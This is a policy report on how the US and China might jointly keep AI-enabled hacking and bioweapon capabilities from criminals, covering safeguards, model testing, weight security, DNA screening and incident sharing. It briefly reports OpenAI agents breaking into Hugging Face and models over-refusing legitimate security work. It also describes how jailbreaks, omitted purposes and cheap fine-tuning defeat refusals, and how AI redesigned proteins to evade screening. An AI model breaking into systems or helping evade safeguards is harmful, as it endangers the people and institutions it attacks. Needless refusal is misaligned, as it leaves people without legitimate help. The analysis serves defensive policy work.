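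The simulation was also easier than many real targets. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The tests began with the attacker already having access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems under those conditions, but said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one. Many clinics, town halls and small suppliers have weak defenses, though a large bank is probably well defended.

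Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests to see how unusual Mythos Preview was. Most of them measured how well models write exploits, which are working methods of using a known flaw to break into a system. The version that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Its advantage in finding new flaws was less clear. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

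Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. Epoch AI replied that many of those comparisons used the weaker early version, or tests on which both models were already near the maximum score. Even so, the lead is only seven months. On the earlier trend, other developers would reach the April level by about November 2026, and Anthropic released a modestly stronger model, Mythos 5, in June. Restricting one company's model therefore keeps a capability from criminals only for months, and somebody has to repair the software in that time.

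There is already evidence of criminals using AI. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to extort money from them. Google's researchers later traced an exploit for a previously unknown flaw to an AI model, which had apparently noticed a mistake in how a program checked logins. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* describes this case as one of several recent ones involving criminals and state hackers. IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026) reports that the security company Recorded Future counted 2,978 servers running ARTEX, twice as many as a month before. ARTEX is a freely available AI agent that carries out break-ins largely by itself.

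These figures show that criminals want these tools and can get some of them, but they don't directly measure how much the tools help criminals. The extortionist might have robbed fewer victims without Claude, or the same number more slowly, and a count of servers doesn't show who operates them or how often the operators succeed.

### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is thinner and, so far, less alarming. In a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. On the main outcome, 5.2% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

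Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, a difference of one person. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to about six points better. The trial gives no sign that AI helped novices finish the work, but it cannot rule out that AI nearly doubled their chances.

The trial also cannot show how later models would affect the result. A model that is better at troubleshooting failed experiments might change it, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with models from 2026. The participants were not much like the most dangerous users, either. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. A group like that might gain more from AI than a beginner would, because its members could act on the advice.

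Chan worries about specialised software for designing biological molecules as well as general-purpose chatbots, and the trial does not settle whether that worry is justified either. For now, the case for a joint rule on biology depends on how much harm a single successful attack would do. An engineered disease would spread across borders wherever it started, so both governments have reason to act even if the probability is small. In cybersecurity, they can point to attacks that have already happened.

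### Whose list of terrorists?

Washington and Beijing agree that terrorists should not have dangerous AI, but they sometimes disagree about who is a terrorist. The UN Security Council's list of people and groups associated with Islamic State and al-Qaeda offers a partial solution. Every government has to freeze the assets of those listed, stop them travelling and deny them weapons. The committee in charge of the list includes all 15 Council members and decides by consensus, so neither the United States nor China can have a name added over the other's objection. An AI agreement could use this list to avoid a new argument about what terrorism means.

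The two governments would still disagree about particular names. China held up the UN listing of Masood Azhar, the leader of a militant group based in Pakistan, for years before allowing it in 2019. The UN listed the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement, which China blames for attacks in Xinjiang, in 2002. The United States removed the group from one of its own terrorist lists in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed.

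American companies would be reluctant to look for that group's members among their users if they suspected Beijing would apply the label to peaceful Uyghur activists. They would have some reason to suspect this, because China's security officials define dangerous uses of AI broadly. China's spy chief has warned that people could use the technology to threaten political and ideological stability, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*. A joint rule would have to exclude people for planning violence or serious crime, not for their opinions.

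The Islamic State and al-Qaeda list also does not help exclude ordinary criminals. Ransomware gangs change their names often, and many of their members are known only by online aliases. The two governments could exclude them by what they do, such as extorting hospitals, without naming them.

### North Korea, Iran and Russia

American officials regularly accuse North Korea, Iran and Russia of ignoring international norms in cyberspace. An agreement to exclude those governments would cover some of the world's most capable hackers, but China would have to join the United States against a treaty ally (North Korea), an important oil supplier (Iran) and its closest major partner (Russia).

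North Korea is the most plausible of the three. China voted for the UN sanctions that followed North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and for tougher ones up to 2017, so there is already a list of North Korean people and organisations that both governments once accepted. North Korea's hackers also behave much like a criminal gang. UN experts investigated 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies from 2017 to 2023, which brought in about $3 billion.

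Anthropic reported in 2025 that North Koreans had used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at American technology companies under false identities, earning wages for the regime. According to Axios, Google found North Korean state hackers experimenting with AI to exploit software flaws.

China has become less willing to add to the sanctions or enforce them. In May 2022 it joined Russia in vetoing an American draft that would have tightened them and frozen the assets of the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. Two years later Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored compliance, and China abstained. Beijing might therefore accept an AI rule based on the existing sanctions list, particularly if the rule dealt with theft from banks, but a new list that named North Korea's hackers would repeat a proposal China has already rejected.

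Agreeing to exclude Iran would be harder. UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025 after European governments used a procedure in the 2015 nuclear agreement. China and Russia said those governments had no right to use it, so Washington and Beijing disagree even about whether the sanctions are in force. The United States and Israel then began a military campaign against Iran in February 2026, and Beijing would now see excluding Iran from AI as taking America's side in a war.

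Russia cannot be put on a UN list because, as a permanent member of the Security Council, it can veto any sanctions against itself. China is also unwilling to be seen siding with Washington against Moscow. Sullivan recalls that the short Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, and talks with Washington risked exposing a difference between Moscow and Beijing. Trump might not want Russia listed either, since he signed a declaration on strategic stability with Xi and Putin in Shenzhen.

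A list of excluded actors might achieve little by itself. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software that it linked, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence. The program sent requests to Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the American platform Hugging Face, and used the replies to decide which commands to run on a victim's computer. Neither company knew it had provided part of the attack, and neither could have stopped it by checking customers' names against a sanctions list, because Russian intelligence officers do not register under their own names.

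### The attack on French refrigerators

An attack on 11 October 2026 tested how the two governments respond when a state is the suspect and AI may have been involved. That night, hackers changed the settings of refrigeration equipment at about 700 shops in France, and food spoiled and some of the equipment caught fire. On 9 November, France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The French cybersecurity agency cited the hackers' infrastructure, a connection to a propaganda outlet and traces of Farsi, according to KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026). Iran called the accusation baseless.

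China took the attack seriously before France named a culprit. On 28 October, China's Ministry of State Security published an article about the spoiled food, with advice on passwords and remote access to industrial equipment. Washington and Beijing thus saw the same danger and might have discussed it without much difficulty.

The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model* reported that Bessent told the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, on 12 November that the Iranians had used a Chinese model. He added that Chinese models were dangerous because they had no guardrails. Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* responded by citing Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor, who noted that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. Hu thought Washington wanted another pretext for holding back China's technology.

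The public evidence does not support a firm claim about any model. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers found Iranian hackers using AI for attacks on critical infrastructure. According to IntelFusions, Recorded Future has seen a group that probably belongs to the accused unit running AI tools on its own servers, but has not independently connected the group to the French attack. *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, from the Israeli news site ynet, mentions possible links between the hackers' tools and servers running Claude, an American model, but says nobody has shown that Claude was used in the attacks.

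AI could plausibly have helped. Ynet reports that the Israeli security company Claroty used it to repeat, in 28 minutes, research on industrial cooling systems that had originally taken about half a year. The speedup is striking, but the people running the experiment were experts who already knew what there was to find.

The order of events matters more to an agreement than which model was used. France took four weeks to name a suspect, and three days later Bessent used the case to make an argument about Chinese technology. If an exclusion took effect only after both governments agreed on who was responsible, it would come too late to stop an attack, and they might never agree.

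### Proxies, tolerated criminals and contractors

The unit that France accused also shows how hard it is to separate state from non-state actors. It often appears online as CyberAv3ngers, styled as an activist group, according to The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026). Handala, which recently stole data on American prisoners and sent bomb threats to jails, calls itself a pro-Palestinian collective. American authorities link it to Iran's intelligence ministry, according to Gulf News' *From FBI chief to US jails*.

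Other groups may be independent. ABC News' *Iranian-backed hackers go to work after US strikes* reports that researchers at the security firm Trustwave had identified more than 60 pro-Iranian hacker groups by June 2025, some with ties to the army or intelligence services and others with none. European governments have also accused Iran of recruiting proxies for physical attacks, and Arab News' *France supermarket hack marks new phase in Iran’s shadow war* notes that cyber operations have the further advantage of being easy to deny.

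Some criminals work mainly for themselves but have a government's protection. In 2019 the US Treasury sanctioned Evil Corp, a Russian gang that stole from banks, and said its leader had also worked for Russia's security service. The gang was a non-state actor when it stole from banks, but may not have been one when it worked for the state.

Private contractors can also mix government work with hacking on their own initiative. In March 2025, the US Justice Department charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with hacking for Chinese security agencies. Prosecutors said the company sometimes chose targets on its own initiative and charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. Iran uses companies too, and SC Media's *New attack techniques utilized by Iranian cyber group Emennet Pasargad* reports that one of them used generative AI in operations against Sweden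 and Israel.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which deals with weapons of mass destruction, defines a non-state actor as one acting without a state's "lawful authority". That definition might cover even a gang that an official had quietly encouraged. An AI agreement could copy it, but each government would still have to decide whether a contractor's work was lawful, and would probably judge its own contractors leniently.

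Denials could sometimes make an agreement easier. Because Iran denies any part in the French attack, China could agree to exclude CyberAv3ngers as a criminal group without accusing Tehran. Such an exclusion would be weak, since hackers can quickly abandon a name. Qi sees a more general problem, because companies, researchers, platforms and individual developers all stand between governments and the people who misuse AI. He does not think promises between states can reach all of them.

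### The two governments as suspects

For many American officials, the most worrying hackers work for China. Salt Typhoon, a hacking operation linked to Beijing, may have exposed the phone data of nearly every American, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Hackers tied to the Chinese state also remain inside American critical infrastructure. In December 2025, the administration dropped plans for sanctions over Salt Typhoon, at least temporarily, because officials feared sanctions could endanger the trade deal with Beijing.

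In November 2025, Anthropic accused the Chinese government of using Claude to automate parts of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations worldwide, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). If the accusation is true, a government proposed as a partner in keeping hackers away from American models has itself used one for hacking.

Beijing rejects such accusations and makes similar ones. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in July that the United States had long carried out systematic cyberattacks around the world and used cybersecurity as a pretext to smear China, according to Global Times' *China opposes spreading false cybersecurity information for political purposes* (2026). China has also long objected to sanctions that the Security Council has not authorised. In its view, Washington accuses a country, judges the evidence itself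 and then expects others to enforce the penalty. For that reason alone, Beijing would reject any list of irresponsible states drawn up by the US Treasury.

Some Americans doubt China's good faith in the talks. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told reporters that China had used the Biden-era meetings mainly to gather information. She suggested watching whether Beijing sends technical experts this time. Sharing detailed intelligence about suspected hackers with the Chinese delegation would be risky, because the delegation might pass it on to them.

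The two governments would find it easier to agree on what AI models must refuse to do than on which countries to exclude. If a model refuses to write an attack on a power grid, it refuses a North Korean officer and a teenager alike, and nobody has to prove who asked. The rule would not need a list of excluded countries, so China would not have to denounce its friends. However, a strict version would also block the two governments' own hackers, which neither government is likely to accept. The National Security Agency, which runs many American spying operations, was already testing Mythos before Trump left for Beijing.

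## Measures to keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors

A rule about what AI models must refuse only affects people who ask a company's model for help. A terrorist group or criminal gang could also steal a model's weights, rent computers to run a copy, or buy the laboratory materials it needs to act on advice it already has. Different businesses control these routes, so joint measures, all of which are still proposals, would have to cover AI developers, cloud companies and DNA suppliers.

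### Accounts on a company's model

Most people use frontier models through an account with the developer, whose servers receive every request. Besides using output safeguards, the developer can monitor an account over several weeks, which helps it detect attackers who split forbidden tasks into innocent-looking pieces. Asking how a hospital's software handles passwords is ordinary, and so is asking for a program that tests them. If the same customer then asks how to erase the program's traces, the developer has reason to worry.

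Safeguards also obstruct legitimate work. A security team may need a working exploit to test a fix, and some vaccine researchers have to handle dangerous viruses. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. American models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests for help investigating, so it used GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

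Developers try to solve this problem with tiered access. The public gets a model with strict safeguards, while users get more help if the company has checked their identity and purpose. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, is a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive questions about hacking and biology. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that by July the US government was limiting the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic's programme for defenders had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese.

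Z.ai adopted a similar system in August for GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws. It gave selected security partners access in controlled environments and delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety publicly as a reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model after publication.

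Chinese law already requires public online services to check who their users are, usually through a mobile phone number. But China's generative AI rules apply to companies that serve the public in mainland China, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. A Chinese company that sells access only to customers abroad may therefore have weaker obligations towards the users who worry Washington. The United States has no general law requiring AI companies to identify their users, and American developers mostly set their own checks.

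A joint measure would require companies in both countries to refuse an agreed list of tasks, test their safeguards before release, and verify anyone given access to sensitive functions. The governments would have to write the list and check that companies follow it. China would also need to cover services sold abroad, and the United States would need a new law or some other way to bind companies that do not comply voluntarily. Hass and Chan discussed a lighter version in May, with nonbinding guidelines and shared definitions of high-risk uses.

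MacCarthy and Schonander prefer "parallel" action, in which each country adopts good practices for its own reasons and tells the other what it has learned. They oppose making either country's safeguards conditional on the other's. Parallel action would be easier to start than a negotiation, but a company that wanted to avoid the expense could point to a competitor in the other country that had done nothing.

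Criminals can pass an identity check with stolen documents or a front company, as North Koreans have done to get remote jobs. They can also buy access from a dishonest employee of an approved customer. Stricter checks would help with these cases but would also exclude independent researchers who find many software flaws and have no large employer to vouch for them.

### What independent tests show

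The best public evidence on Chinese safeguards comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers gave the model 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when testers added a jailbreak, which is text meant to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. They used the most effective of the 30 publicly known jailbreaks they had tried.

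By contrast, GLM-5.2 never refused when the testers requested exploits without announcing a crime. The ten tasks involved building exploits for known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, with up to 300 turns allowed for each. The model's safeguards apparently react more to the stated purpose than to the work, so a gang could get help by not stating its purpose.

The nonprofit SaferAI reached a harsher verdict, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. SaferAI's findings probably differ from CAISI's first result because the two groups chose different tasks, so any joint standard would have to specify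 the tasks carefully.

British and American testers found the same weakness in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its safeguards did not stop it from writing exploits or attacking a simulated network, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that AISI also used for Mythos, and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, but the testers had turned off safeguards that the public versions have. An attacker may therefore prefer a less capable model whose safeguards don't block the attack.

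For biology, the research group SecureBio wrote a test with three kinds of question, which SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts and sorted them by who should get an answer:

| Subject of the prompt | Number | Member of the public | Verified researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most dangerous information | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |
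| Useful research that someone could misuse | 149 | Refuse | Answer |
| Harmless biology, some of it close to dangerous topics | 144 | Answer | Answer |

SecureBio tried the prompts on 52 models. On questions that a model should refuse to answer for the public, refusal rates ranged from below 10% to almost 100%. The best open-weight model refused less than half of them. Almost every model answered almost all the harmless questions, and none answered fewer than 75%. Strict safeguards can therefore leave a model useful for ordinary biology, although the most cautious models refused more harmless questions on subjects close to the dangerous ones.

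The same test shows why a promise made at a model's release is insufficient. Over three months, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became much more likely to refuse dangerous questions, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 became less likely to. Developers can change a hosted model's safeguards without releasing a new model, so testing has to continue after release. SecureBio has not yet tested jailbreak resistance, or prompts in Chinese or any other language besides English.

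Beijing could object to the American tests because CAISI belongs to the government of China's main rival and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai's service may use. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has run a safety benchmark with Chinese companies since April 2024, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The academy could check Chinese services against an agreed list while CAISI checked American ones.

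Chinese safeguards may also be improving. In a 2025 test by NIST, CAISI's parent agency, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better on a similar test in 2026. Its successor may need to do better still, because Z.ai says in its description of the new model, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability grew faster than it expected.

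### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model without an account. In 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model fairly widely with researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. The weights of a restricted model such as Mythos 5 would be much more valuable to a criminal and presumably much harder to get.

Companies can limit the number of employees and machines that can read a model's complete weights, encrypt stored copies, and restrict how quickly data leaves the servers. If the weights take up one trillion bytes and the servers can send out only one million bytes a second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy everything, which gives the company time to notice. A patient thief could still hide the transfer among ordinary answers to customers, and an employee might carry the weights out on a drive.

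A joint measure could require developers to meet a minimum security standard and report the theft of a model to their own government. Each government would also have to decide whether to warn the other. A warning would help the other country defend itself against criminals with the stolen model, but that country's spies would also learn that a copy was available.

Both governments want their own companies to be secure, but each has reasons to break into the other's. American companies have more to lose because they keep the most capable models on private servers. A stolen model could save a Chinese developer the cost of training its own and show the Chinese military what American AI can do. American agencies have less reason to steal Chinese models that anyone can download, but they might still want to steal unreleased ones or sabotage their developers.

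Some Americans argue openly for attacks of this kind. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an article that calls for going "on offense" against Chinese AI developers (CNAS, 2026). On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). China called the accusation groundless. Copying a model this way does not require stealing its weights, but it makes a promise not to steal them harder to believe.

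The United States and China have made a similar promise before. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. The security company FireEye then counted far fewer break-ins by Chinese groups, although the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

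In 2015, the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets online for commercial gain, but both remained free to spy for national security. A frontier model has both commercial and military uses, so a government could steal one and claim the national security exception. A pledge not to steal model weights would have to cover all spying on AI developers, which neither country's intelligence services are likely to accept. It is more realistic for each country to strengthen security at its own AI companies, which would also make it harder for the other country to steal from them.

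### Rented computing power

A gang with a copy of a large model's weights needs powerful computers to run it, but it can rent them. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers, and a criminal with a credit card could do the same.

A joint measure would require cloud companies to verify who is renting advanced chips, keep payment records, and act when someone reports an attack from their servers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. Chinese cloud customers generally have to register under their real names.

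Cloud companies could not catch attackers by looking only for unusually large customers, because an attacker could look like any small business running a chatbot. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, but running a model takes far fewer. If a model uses 50 billion weights for each token, it needs about 100 billion calculations per token. An attack on The Last Ones that used all 100 million tokens AISI allowed would take about 10¹⁹ calculations, one ten-millionth of the reporting threshold.

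Attackers can also take over an honest customer's cloud account, rent from a small company in a third country, or buy their own machines. Cloud companies usually cannot see what customers run without inspecting private data, so their records are more useful for tracing an attack than for preventing one.

In November, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese entities, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The rules restrict customers by nationality to limit China's access to advanced chips, so they would not stop a Russian ransomware gang from renting the same machines.

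### Laboratory materials

Someone who wants to make a virus still has to obtain biological material and work with it successfully, even if an AI model answers all their questions. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialised companies, which build it from a sequence the customer sends. This DNA can contain part of a dangerous virus, so the supplier is well placed to stop an attack.

In DNA synthesis screening, the company making the DNA compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and checks that the customer is a real laboratory with a legitimate purpose. If the sequence matches one of these, a specialist reviews the order. In his reply to Chan, O'Hanlon recommended screening people who want to use advanced synthesis tools.

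This approach may suit biology better than AI. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons partly by controlling the materials. In his reply, Zheng says he thinks this method cannot be copied directly for AI, which is cheap and easy to reproduce. But an AI-assisted biological attack still needs material. Screening would work whichever model an attacker used, including a stolen one, and would reveal little about either country's AI.

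American screening rules are incomplete. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic genetic material only from companies that screen their orders. It covered sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and the minimum was due to fall to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Even under the framework, buyers without federal funding could use companies that did not screen.

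China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, requires buyers to register listed biological agents and important equipment, and forbids individuals from buying them. The law does not explicitly require DNA companies to compare every order with known dangerous sequences. Some companies do this voluntarily, including GenScript, which has large operations in Nanjing and belongs to an international group of suppliers that share a screening procedure.

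A joint rule could require every DNA supplier in both countries to screen orders for dangerous sequences, no matter who pays. It should also cover makers of tabletop machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA. The two governments would have to agree on a list of dangerous sequences and send disguised test orders to see which companies catch them.

In one test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. An attacker could likewise split an order among several companies so that none saw the whole sequence. To prevent that, suppliers would have to compare orders, but customers regard their sequences as trade secrets.

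Cryptography offers a partial solution. Researchers from MIT, Tsinghua University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere helped design SecureDNA, a system that checks encrypted DNA orders without showing the sequences to the people running it. This is a rare case of American and Chinese scientists having already worked on the same safeguard.

AI can also help people evade screening. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft used AI tools to redesign dangerous proteins so that screening programs would not recognise the DNA that encodes them. The programs' makers then improved them, but the new versions still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful. Countries would need to keep updating a common standard, and people could still avoid it by ordering from suppliers in countries that don't follow it.

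### Sharing information about attempted misuse

Chan proposes that the United States and China share what they learn when companies catch dangerous users. Otherwise, after an American company closes a gang's account, the gang may sign up the next day with a Chinese company that knows nothing about it.

The company would first record what the user tried to do and how the model responded. It would then remove information about unrelated customers and pass the case to its government or to an industry group. Its government would decide what to release, and the other government would warn companies in its own country. Chan suggests that government agencies and industry groups receive the reports, but the two countries would still have to choose which ones, and an agency that also hacks foreign targets would be a poor choice.

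| Information | How the recipient could use it | Reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| The activity and its likely aim | Look for similar attempts | Could show which customers a company is watching |
| Sample requests and answers | Test whether its own models would help | Could contain a working attack |
| Patterns of use | Search for matching accounts | Could show hackers how to avoid detection |
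| Suspected people or groups | Close accounts or begin an investigation | Could expose informants, innocent people or a government's own hackers |

Chan's Track II essay included possible individuals and groups, but in his May interview with Hass he spoke only of "categories" of attackers. The later version would be safer for both governments but less useful to an investigator, because a company warned about a category such as "ransomware gang" would still not know which account to close.

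Sample requests can be risky to share because they may describe an unrepaired software flaw. Since 2021, China has required makers of software and hardware to report flaws to the government within 48 hours of learning about them, and American agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own operations. Each side could fear that the other would exploit the flaws described in its warnings. They might therefore share a flaw only after its maker had fixed it, which would be too late for some victims.

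China's Data Security Law also forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign police or courts without official approval. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consulting firm, told VOA that the incident channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information (*US, China plan AI incident channel*).

Past police work shows that the two countries can share information about criminals neither wants to protect. In 2017, American investigators gave Chinese police a tip about an online fentanyl seller, and the two sides pursued the case together. A Chinese court convicted nine people in 2019, the same year China placed all variants of fentanyl under legal control. Direct shipments to the United States fell, but Mexican gangs made more of the drug from Chinese ingredients.

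The cooperation was also easy to interrupt. In August 2022, China suspended work with the United States on drugs and several other kinds of crime to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The two countries resumed their drug talks after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. An AI arrangement would need protection from unrelated disputes, because a warning about a cyberattack would be worthless if it arrived 15 months late. Even then, it would be hard to prevent a government from suspending the arrangement.

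The 2015 hacking agreement created a hotline, regular talks on cybercrime, and procedures for asking the other side's police for help. Officials met several times, but the talks lapsed after 2017. The talks were useful mainly for crimes such as online fraud, while Washington's largest complaints were about people it thought worked for the Chinese state.

Counterterrorism was harder because the two governments disagreed about the suspects. In 2002, the United States let Chinese officials question Uyghur prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. American authorities later concluded that the men were not enemy fighters and refused to send them to China, where they might have been mistreated.

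The fentanyl case is the best of these models for sharing information about AI misuse. It began with evidence of a specific crime, and China had no political interest in protecting the suspects. Extortion of hospitals would meet both conditions if the hackers did not work for either state.

### A gang refused by an American model

A ransomware gang trying to break into a hospital's computers might find an old flaw that the hospital has not repaired, but be unable to write a reliable exploit. If an American model refuses to write one and the company closes the gang's account, the gang could open an account with a Chinese service, describe itself as a security firm and ask again.

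If the Chinese service behaves as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's test, it helps the gang, and the American refusal has delayed them by perhaps an hour. The Chinese company doesn't know about the previous attempt, and the new request doesn't mention a hospital or a ransom.

Under parallel safeguards, the Chinese service would treat exploit-writing as sensitive work, whatever purpose the customer stated, and ask for proof that the firm existed and had permission to test the target. Suppose, for illustration, that the American service stops 95% of such requests and the Chinese one independently stops 50%. A gang that tries each service once would fail 47.5% of the time. Raising the American rate to 99% would increase that only to 49.5%, while raising the Chinese rate to 95% instead would increase it to about 90%. A gang that can reword its request and try again will succeed more often than these figures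 suggest.

The gang might still get access by using a real security firm's stolen identity. Sharing information could help, because the American company would have recorded part of the gang's code, its method of payment and the flaw it wanted to exploit. If those details reached the Chinese company in time, the company could look for a matching account.

The warning would have to be specific. Suppose the Chinese service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to criminals. A general pattern that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would flag about 10,000 honest accounts, and fewer than 1% of all flagged accounts would belong to criminals. If matching against the gang's own code reduced the error to one honest account in a million, the company would wrongly flag only about ten and could check every case by hand.

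Police would still have to find the gang, which might be in a country that cooperates with neither government. The gang could also get its exploit in other ways, such as by running an open-weight model on a rented server, where neither company would see the request.

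## Open-weight models

A gang that runs an open-weight model on a rented server has no account with the model's developer. The developer never sees the gang's requests, so it cannot notice an attack or cut anyone off. Identity checks, monitoring and warnings about suspicious accounts all depend on users reaching the model through a company's service.

Built-in refusals offer little protection either, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. Anthropic tried this with GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model released in August, and weakened its refusals while preserving most of its ordinary abilities, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Removing such safeguards costs a few thousand dollars of computing, according to a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee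 on China.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. If a hosted model proves more dangerous than expected, the company can restrict it the same day. With open weights, the company can delete its own copy and ask platforms to do the same, but other copies will remain on private machines, and their owners can pass them on.

Large models still need expensive hardware. *GLM-5.3* reports that the model requires at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. That stops casual users from running it, but not a gang that can rent a server.

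### How far open models trail

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Moonshot AI's open Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored 159.4. The scores are imprecise (Kimi K2.6's plausible range is 148 to 159), so the average is more reliable than any single comparison.

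A model's general ability only roughly predicts its hacking ability, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured separately in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older. In The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the open-weight lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

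| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier figure | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The AISI range mostly describes GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the simulated network than a closed model that was seven months older and was behind the frontier even at release.

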